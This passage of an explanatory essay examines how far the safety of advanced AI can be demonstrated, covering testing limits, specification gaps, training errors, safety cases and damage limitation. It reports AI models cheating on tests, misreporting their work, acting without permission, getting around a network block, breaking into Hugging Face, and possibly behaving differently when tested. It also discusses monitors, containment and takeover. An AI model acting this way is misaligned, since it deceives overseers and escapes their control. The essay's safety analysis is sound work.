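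The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain part of this. But when the answers to the same question were split into longer and shorter ones, the longer answers varied much more from run to run, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

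From this, the paper predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

A critic on the LessWrong forum argued that the paper drew conclusions about superintelligence that its experiments couldn't support. The critic said that in most of the experiments on model size, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. The critic also objected to the word "incoherence", because a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent, while a system with almost no errors counts as incoherent if those errors are random.

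Invented numbers for two models show why this matters:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share due to variance | 50% | 80% |

The larger model is more "incoherent", meaning that variance makes up a larger share of its error, but its total error is a quarter of the smaller model's and its variance is less than half. A rising share of variance therefore doesn't mean that accidents become more common.

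One of the researchers replied that the blog post had been hasty and apologised for it. The revised version says that the relationship between intelligence and incoherence is inconsistent, and that the measure of incoherence is separate from total error. The researcher stood by the result on reasoning length, and argued that measured trends predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

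The critic seems right about the extrapolation. The experiments used 2025 models on tasks with known answers, which is far from a superintelligent system running a power plant. The finding about length looks much stronger. It matters for the engineering position because a vote among several runs, like a vote among redundant parts, can't remove an error they all share. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same.

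METR records only whether a run succeeded, and an agent can fail the same task in a different way each time, so METR's unanimous runs don't necessarily contradict this picture. A system also has to do any averaging before it takes an irreversible action, for example by comparing ten plans for opening a valve before it opens the valve.

Hägele and colleagues also warn that if greater capability removes the other errors, most of those that remain may come from designers training the system towards the wrong target. Such errors would show up as bias. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of failure with Hibbard's smiling faces.

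### Fewer failures per task, but more and larger tasks

The number of accidents depends on how often a system fails and how many tasks people give it, and the harm also depends on how much damage each failure does. If a system fails a tenth as often but people give it twenty times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. If they also trust it with power stations and not just spreadsheets, the harm may increase by much more than that.

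As AI agents improve, they can become less likely to fail at each task while their total number of failures rises, because they are given more work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The amount of work agents do for each OpenAI researcher has meanwhile grown elevenfold. If the number of two-to-four-hour tasks grew by the same factor, failures on them rose about eightfold.

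That last figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured working time, not the number of tasks. The company also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff delegated harder tasks, the success rates understate how much the models improved, and the change is an example of people using new reliability to take on more difficult work.

These success rates are well below what METR's tests suggest for similar models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. It adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79%) and least often at writing code for running and serving models (25%).

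Accidents can fall even as use grows. Airlines carried more than ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1970, yet fewer people died in crashes, because the risk of each flight fell faster than traffic grew. But an airliner in 2019 did much the same job as one in 1970, while AI agents keep getting new kinds of work, so experience with their old work is less useful for predicting the next failure. In the 2026 test accidents, an open internet connection was dangerous because the models were skilled at breaking into computers.

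### How long a test has to last

The designers of an extremely reliable system could try to show its reliability by running it for a long time without a failure. If its hazard rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For a rate of 3/t, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. So after t hours without a failure, the designers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/t.

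This is weaker than people might expect. A century without an accident still leaves open a rate of three accidents per century.

The same rule applies to tasks. If a system completes n different tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on METR's 228 tasks would show only that the system fails less than about 1.3% of the time on tasks of that kind. METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs of a task tend to give the same result, so they add less information than new tasks would. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 different tasks completed without a failure. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that a 50% success rate does nothing to address reliability. A test set of METR's size is also too small to show the level of reliability that safety engineers need.

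Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. If the machine fails once, the required time rises by more than half.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a person starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing, they should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without a failure. Anyone who is confident in a rate of one failure in a billion hours after a few years of testing must have been almost as confident beforehand.

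Butler and Finelli, also writing in 1993, considered running many copies at once. If a system is expected to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait for a failure is over a million years with one machine and 114 years with 10,000. But software is much easier to copy than an aircraft computer. A million copies of an AI system could accumulate three billion hours in about four months, which at first sight removes the problem.

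But running a million copies for four months is a poor substitute for running one copy for 342,000 years, because some faults appear only after a system has been on for a long time. In 2015, American regulators warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its electrical power if its generator control units stayed on for 248 days. A counter inside the units would overflow, and they could all shut down together. A four-month test would not have revealed this fault, however many copies it included.

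The copies also all run during the same four months. If a failure requires a rare event that affects everyone, such as a financial crash or a solar storm, probably none of the million copies will encounter it, and if the event does happen, they may all fail at once. For such failures, the test provides four months of evidence, not 342,000 years. For the same reason, copies that receive nearly identical inputs add little evidence.

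Designers could try to avoid these enormous tests by measuring each safeguard separately. If two safeguards each fail less than once in 30,000 emergencies, and they fail independently, both will fail in less than about one emergency in a billion. About 90,000 emergencies without a failure would be enough to establish that limit for each safeguard. But Knight and Leveson's programmers did not achieve independence, and Butler and Finelli thought no feasible experiment could establish it at such low failure rates. Engineers can also create rare dangers on purpose and then allow for how seldom they occur in practice. This can save an enormous amount of time, but only if the engineers have thought of the danger and know how often it occurs.

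A test record also goes out of date. The formula holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same, but developers replace AI models within months, and a new version may have faults that the old one lacked. A system that learns while it works changes even without an update. A system's surroundings change too, partly because people give it harder work once it has passed tests on easier work.

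A sufficiently capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because that suggests people would notice more serious problems too, but it warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. If a superintelligent system can tell a test from real work, its designers can't use the 3/t rule to predict its behaviour in real work, however long they test it.

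## What designers must get right before a system can be trusted to prevent accidents

A superintelligent system can't prevent accidents that happen while it is being built. People have to build it, probably with help from weaker AI, and it starts out with whatever mistakes they made. It can correct some of them, such as a wrong melting point for steel. But it judges what counts as a mistake by the goals and habits of reasoning its designers gave it, so a mistake in those may survive, as with Hibbard's smileys.

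Designers can't rely on tests to find their mistakes if the system may recognise a test and behave differently. They need a specification that leaves out nothing important, a small set of parts they have to take on trust, and training that rewards what they meant to reward. They also need a system that is not only able to prevent accidents but tries to.

### A lander that followed its requirements

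Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on independent missile programs with John Knight, later argued that reliability and safety are different. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes accidents in which every part meets its own specification and the harm comes from a combination of behaviours that nobody specified. More reliable parts won't prevent these accidents, because the parts are already working as specified. Leveson wants designers to start from the harm they want to avoid, work out what the whole system must never do, and identify which parts have to enforce each of those limits.

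One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that lost contact with Earth as it reached Mars in December 1999. The lander was meant to open its legs about 1,500 metres up, while it hung from a parachute, and then slow itself with engines. A sensor in each leg would detect the ground, and the computer would then shut down the engines.

The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs sprang open. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that the engineers understood this and required the software to ignore it. In outline, the program worked like this:

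```
100 times a second, starting before the legs open:
    if a leg sensor signals touchdown twice in a row, let landed = yes
    if height is 40 metres or less and landed = yes, shut down the engines
```

When the legs opened, the false signal set *landed* to yes. Nothing happened at first, because the lander was still far above 40 metres, but nothing set *landed* back to no either. At 40 metres the program would have cut the engines. The lander was due to be falling at about 13 metres per second by then, and Martian gravity would have brought it to the ground at

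√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

about nine times the planned landing speed. One more line, setting *landed* to no at 40 metres, would have prevented this.

The engineers had written a requirement that the computer should not use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. The program met this requirement in a sense, because it stored the data early but didn't act on it then. The programmers worked from more detailed requirements that didn't mention the false signal, so they had no reason to think that storing the data was dangerous.

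Testing could have caught the error. But NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that no test plan required the software to withstand false signals. It adds that engineers never repeated the full test of the legs after correcting some wiring.

The software flaw was real, but nobody can be certain that it caused the loss of the lander. JPL, which produced the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), also ran the mission, and its investigators had no data from the descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling but accepts that other causes are possible.

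Formally proving that the program met its written requirements would not have exposed the flaw, because the program provably shuts down the engines only after two touchdown signals in a row, and only at 40 metres or below. An attempt to prove that the engines never stop while all the legs are off the ground would have failed immediately, but someone would have had to think of trying it.

### Who confirms a missing requirement

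A superintelligent reviewer would very probably have found the missing requirement. The sensor tests, the program and the landing plan were all available, and everybody agreed that the lander shouldn't drop from 40 metres. When people agree on the aim and the facts are on file, finding a missing requirement takes only reasoning.

Other gaps depend on what people want. Suppose a system runs a dam during a storm. It can release water early, which will certainly flood some farms, or hold the water back, which has a 1% chance of flooding a town. A superintelligent system could estimate these chances better than anyone, but somebody would still have to decide how many farms are worth flooding to spare the town that risk. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping them include every property they care about.

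The designers then have to check the system's help. One good way would be to ask it for situations that the specification allows but people wouldn't want. An engineer can confirm a claim like "This program may stop the engines at 40 metres" in a simulator without trusting the system that made it.

A small program can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check that a specification includes everything people care about. The system can find examples of what the specification omits, but no number of examples shows that the list is complete. If the system stops finding new ones, there may be none left, or it may be missing the same things as its designers, or it may be withholding some.

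The number of requirements is also a problem. If the system proposes 100,000 requirements and a reader spends one minute on each, reading them all takes about 40 weeks of full-time work. The designers could have other AI systems read them, but then they would have to trust those systems.

### What people have to take on trust

A guarantee's trusted base is the set of parts that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that this base can be larger than it looks.

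A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a machine can run. The compiler is itself a program, translated by an earlier version of itself. Thompson pointed out that somebody could alter a compiler so that it adds a hidden flaw to certain programs and adds the alteration to every new version of itself. They could then delete the alteration from the compiler's readable text. Anyone who inspected that text would find nothing wrong, but every later version would still contain the alteration.

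Thompson was describing sabotage, but AI systems can pass on traits in a similar way without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists contained nothing a reader would connect with owls. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different starting points. A designer who uses one generation of AI to produce training data for the next could therefore read every line of that data and still miss a fault it passes on.

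The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a good way to detect hidden flaws in compilers. An engineer translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden flaw, the final file should match it bit for bit. A flaw could escape detection only if the unrelated compiler had it too.

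Nobody can do the same with a neural network, because no readable text determines what its billions of numbers should be, and two training runs usually produce different numbers. Designers can train two systems separately and compare what they do, but both may make the same errors, as the student programmers did.

A superintelligent system that offered to guarantee anyone's safety would therefore leave people with at least the following to check for themselves:

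| Part | What a fault in it could do | A check that doesn't rely on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accept an invalid proof | Separate teams write their own small checkers |
| Compiler and processor | Run something other than the verified program | Use unrelated compilers and different chips |
| Specification | Permit harm | People judge examples in a simulator |
| World model | Make the proof irrelevant to the real machine | Take measurements with separate instruments |
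| Training data and scoring | Teach the wrong behaviour | People inspect samples and try to fool the scoring |
| Records of what the system did | Conceal a fault | Store them where nobody can rewrite them |
| Stop control | Leave people unable to intervene | Build it outside the system and practise using it |

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can already stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to provide its own.

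However, the trusted base may grow as AI improves. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a prediction by Paul Christiano, the founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, that people will soon struggle to follow large parts of AI development and will need AI to measure and review other AI. Unless people can check an AI reviewer's conclusions, the reviewer becomes part of the trusted base, and it is far harder to inspect than a 300-line proof checker.

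### Training errors that developers found

Developers train a modern AI model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader mistakenly gives bad behaviour a high score, the model can learn to repeat it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the measured results looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would block future releases over such concerns even if no measurements supported them.

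Training data can also go missing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in May 2025, describes early versions that were too willing to follow harmful instructions. Engineers found they had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this.

A less visible mistake involved the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers check this text for signs of cheating, so they try to keep it from affecting the model's rewards in training. If it does affect them, a model can score better by writing innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally let the chain of thought affect rewards in some training runs.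 The affected models ranged from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI corrected the rewards, extended its automatic checks for the error and asked three outside organisations to review its analysis. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that the same kind of error had affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI found no clear sign that its models had become harder to monitor, which is reassuring. But the error had persisted through several releases, and it could have undermined the evidence developers use to find other errors.

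Some faults appear only in use. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model for long tasks that had taken actions its developers didn't want and hadn't caught in testing before deployment. The company paused access, built new tests, and added a monitor that can interrupt a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. This shows that the monitor works on failures like those already seen, but designers of a much more capable model would also want to know whether it catches new kinds.

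Somebody noticed each of these mistakes and chose to publish it, so we can't tell from them how many others there are. They do show that careful, well-funded teams make ordinary errors in training and sometimes repeat them for months.

### Why ability isn't enough

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to improve on its flagship model. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on the reasons in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

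A system that people rely on to prevent accidents has to report its own faults and accept delay while people check them. Intelligence makes the system better at doing these things or at avoiding them, depending on whether they are among its aims.

A small calculation shows how the incentives can go wrong. Suppose training gives a system 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for stopping to report a fault. The system finds a fault in itself that has a 1% chance of causing an accident if it continues. The designers set a penalty of L points for an accident, so continuing earns on average

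0.99 − 0.01L.

Stopping is better only if the penalty, L, is above 99. If the system can hide nine accidents out of ten and still collect its point, continuing earns 0.999 − 0.001L, and L must be above 999 to make stopping better. The better the system is at hiding accidents, the less a given penalty deters it. If designers instead reward the system for reporting faults, it can gain by reporting faults that don't exist.

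Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, even if the model never does a calculation like this. In his lectures, Christiano argues that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's view that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

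A system that cared about the accident itself would have no reason to hide it. It is hard for designers to build such a system and to know that they have succeeded. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that smarter models meet situations increasingly far from their training, where the values they learned may not carry over. He thinks future systems must hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

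### Whether the first attempt has to succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that designers will get only one real attempt. People can study and correct an AI system's faults while it is too weak to overpower them, but once it is strong enough, a fault in its goals could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct it. Methods that worked on weaker systems must therefore work the first time on one that no one could safely test.

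Yudkowsky and Soares think the history of engineering gives reason to worry about superintelligence. Nobody can repair a space probe by hand after launch. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for the one case that the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence poses all these difficulties at once, and that engineers understand neural networks much less well than they understand reactors.

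The history of Mars landings only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Mars Polar Lander, which was lost, fits their argument because its software first faced real landing conditions during the mission itself. But America's first attempt to land on Mars, with Viking 1 in 1976, succeeded. In 2012, the Curiosity rover also landed safely, lowered on cables from a hovering rocket platform, a method that engineers couldn't fully test on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that those engineers had reliable equations for gravity and rocket thrust, whereas nobody has equations that predict what a training run will produce.

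NASA also learned from its failure. In 2008 it landed Phoenix, a spacecraft closely related to Mars Polar Lander, after engineers had spent years looking for further faults in the design. People who favour gradual progress hope AI development will go the same way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which people learn from releasing successive systems and not just from theory. But NASA could try again because the earlier accident had destroyed only a spacecraft.

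In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that the critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems might show the same faults in a milder form and help with the research.

How much gradual progress helps depends on the share of faults that give a warning. Suppose a superintelligent system would have 100 dangerous faults if its designers learned nothing from earlier systems. If each fault independently has a 1% chance of staying hidden until it is too late, the chance that none stays hidden is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each fault's chance is 0.1%, the designers catch them all about 90% of the time. Gradual progress can therefore work, but catching most of the faults isn't nearly enough.

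Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the worst faults to be among the hidden ones. A system with a bad goal gains nothing by attempting a takeover it is too weak to win, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence that its goal is good. But AI agents did reveal faults in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the break-in unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize control permanently. It was the kind of warning he had hoped for in 2022, and OpenAI rebuilt its test systems afterwards.

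In 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes for better and calls any such number a subjective opinion. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. A takeover would count as a technical accident, since the system's designers would have believed that it would obey them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while AI research is accelerating.

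That plan needs AI reviewers that are good enough to find the faults, and honest enough to report them, before the systems they review become dangerous. It also needs enough time between generations for developers to examine one system and learn from it before building the next. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and he wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until their security improves. He and Yudkowsky have moved closer together on this point.

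### Safety cases before training continues

Other dangerous industries can require designers to present a safety case before they proceed. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries and consider how developers could apply it to advanced AI.

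On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL training run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

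The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical requirements in some detail:

- On training, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, review the training data both by hand and with AI agents, and keep the chain of thought away from automatic graders. They should also track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which the run can't go ahead.
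- On containment, they should use partly trained models to attack the test environment, so that they can find its gaps and close them.
- On monitoring, they should watch agents live, alert a person on call, and pause a run automatically before it does harm. They should store the records where an agent can't alter them.

The documentation must also cover how the company makes decisions. In thezvi's summary, staff should imagine how the run might fail and write down their objections in advance. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. The developer needs a list of the remaining risks and a way to pause the run and return to an earlier version. After an incident, the developer should look for the root cause and publish its findings.

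These are sensible precautions, and several respond directly to accidents that had already happened. But to show that they are enough, somebody has to connect them to a claim about harm. Suppose a developer claims that a run has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of damaging somebody else's computers. Its evidence is that the model tries to break out in one run in 1,000, that an attempt gets through the containment one time in 1,000, and that the monitor misses one escape in 100. Multiplied together, these give one in 100 million, which seems to meet the target with a tenfold margin.

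A model clever enough to escape containment may also be clever enough to fool the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the true rate of undetected escapes is one in two million and the claim is false. A good safety case would have to state and defend the assumption that containment and the monitor fail independently, and a reviewer should challenge that assumption first.

A poor safety case can be worse than none. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its maker and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger of fuel leaking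 near a hot pipe. A developer that has spent heavily on a training run will face similar pressure to conclude that the run can continue.

thezvi calls OpenAI's list far better than current practice but doubts that completing all of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempt at serious misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That seems right, because an attempt is evidence about the model, whereas the outcome depends partly on the safeguard. Christiano has a broader doubt. As thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports, he thinks developers' risk assessment is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

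The proposal covers only RL training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully trust the models' alignment. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment.

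OpenAI has also accepted some delay. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in August in RL training for its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run while it gathered evidence of alignment. In September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network block. These pauses are short compared with the years NASA spent on Phoenix, and a company that waits longer may fall behind rivals that don't.

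OpenAI gave that cost as a reason for common rules when it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity could help show when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, but it can't show that the safeguards work.

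## How designers can prepare for the accidents that are not prevented

If nobody can show that a powerful system's safeguards will always work, its designers also have to plan for failures. They can aim to keep accidents small, easy to notice quickly, and reversible. Deleting a file meets all three conditions if the computer reports the deletion and a backup exists. Doctors gave the drug DES to millions of pregnant women from the 1940s, and it caused cancer in some of their daughters 15 or 20 years later, so that accident met none of the conditions.

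### Fewer accidents or smaller ones

Suppose a chemical plant leaks once every ten years on average, at random times. Each leak is equally likely to release any amount up to the tank's full 100 tonnes, so the plant loses an average of 500 tonnes a century. The engineers can afford either better valves, which would halve the number of leaks, or a tank half the size, which would halve the average leak. Either option would cut the expected loss to 250 tonnes a century, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how large a leak must be to poison the nearby town.

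| | Expected loss per century | Chance of a disaster in 50 years if it takes 60 tonnes | If it takes 20 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 500 tonnes | 86% | 98% |
| Better valves | 250 tonnes | 63% | 86% |
| Smaller tank | 250 tonnes | 0% | 95% |

Suppose a chemical plant near a town can either install a smaller tank or fit better valves to make leaks less likely. If it takes 60 tonnes to poison the town, the smaller tank removes the danger because it never holds that much. If it takes only 20 tonnes, better valves help more, because most leaks from the smaller tank would still be disasters. Limiting damage therefore works best when it can keep the worst case small enough for people to recover from.

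The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for small tanks with the maxim "what you don't have, can't leak". In 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had been storing large amounts of an intermediate product that it could have used up as it was made.

Designers can apply the same idea to AI by limiting what each system controls. A system that runs one power station can't black out a country by making a mistake. It might still cause a national blackout if it broke into the other power stations, so this limit works better against errors than against a system with a bad goal.

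### What damage limitation costs

Safety margins help when something the designers considered turns out to be more extreme than they expected, as in the Hanford reactor. Margins add expense or reduce performance. Extra weight is much more expensive on an aircraft than in a lift, so an airliner's wing must withstand 1.5 times the largest load engineers expect in service, while lift ropes often have a margin of around ten. An AI system that buys supplies could have a daily spending limit far below what its owner can afford to lose, but the limit would sometimes block a purchase the owner wanted.

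Designers can limit how far an accident spreads by making systems less dependent on one another. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns that cascading failures could take essentially the whole internet offline for an extended period. To keep working through such an outage, a hospital needs local copies of its records and equipment that stands idle most of the time. Managers are tempted to cut these backups because they look wasteful until an outage happens.

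A safe shutdown state limits accidents that get worse while a machine keeps running. But shutting down interrupts service, sometimes unnecessarily, and an automatic shutdown is one more part that can fail, as Perrow warned. Stopping also isn't always enough. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, so three cores melted. If a country relied on a superintelligent system for its power and food, switching the system off could itself cause a disaster.

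Staged deployment limits the harm from faults that show up in ordinary use. Suppose people use a service a million times a day, and its developers give a new version only 1% of that work on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses will do harm about ten times, instead of 1,000 times, before the developers can withdraw the new version. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has only a 1% chance of appearing that day. Staging also delays the full release, which can do harm if the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

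In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan rely heavily on staged deployment. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. This seems right for a robot that takes orders too literally, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has more power. Kapoor and Narayanan call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

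Recovery plans reduce the harm from losing things people can restore, such as data and power supplies. They require spare parts, regular practice and backups that survive the accident. In 2017, malicious software wiped almost every copy of a crucial directory on the shipping company Maersk's network. The copies were connected so that they could keep each other up to date. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

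A rule meant to prevent harm can also hinder recovery. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face couldn't defend itself with frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity skills before release. Those limits may prevent more attacks than they prolong, but a recovery plan should include a way to give defenders access to those skills in an emergency.

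Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for emergency protocols for advanced AI failures that could disrupt essential services. Such protocols can help with recovery only while control can still be regained. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes this limit in a classification of disasters, separating those in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible.

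### Altman's comparison with aviation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for learning from accidents at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) quotes him as saying "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". He thought AI should follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates its accidents.

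Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the worst accident OpenAI had seen (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). Financial Express adds that he wasn't equating it with a plane crash. He meant that if the industry learns quickly from small accidents, it may never have one as serious as a plane crash.

Aviation's safety record is a good reason to copy it. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author calculated that, worldwide, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk roughly halved every decade, so flying became almost forty times safer in about fifty years.

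Investigations contributed to this, and their independence matters. The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA's rules without criticising its own work. It can also legally demand evidence, a power that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, doesn't have over AI developers. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses, partly because pilots might be reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

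Investigation is only part of the explanation, because regulators also certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers. The same type then flies for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of similar aircraft. AI models change much faster, so a lesson about one may not apply to the next.

Most importantly, an air accident is limited in size, and many are survivable. About 95% of the people aboard American airliners in accidents between 1983 and 2000 survived. Manufacturers must show that everyone can leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds using half its exits. In January 2024, an airliner hit a smaller plane on a runway in Tokyo and caught fire. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, though five of the six on the smaller plane died. Even when everyone on board dies, investigators and the rest of the industry are still alive to learn from the accident.

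Aviation became safe after thousands of crashes, so the comparison supports Altman's plan for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which people could investigate and repair. It doesn't support accepting the risk of an AI accident so large that people may not recover from even one.

### What developers have to report

AI has little of aviation's reporting system. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the Hugging Face attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. No policy then in force for managing frontier model risks would have required them to tell even a government. Toner thinks the main blind spot is what AI companies do internally with unreleased systems.

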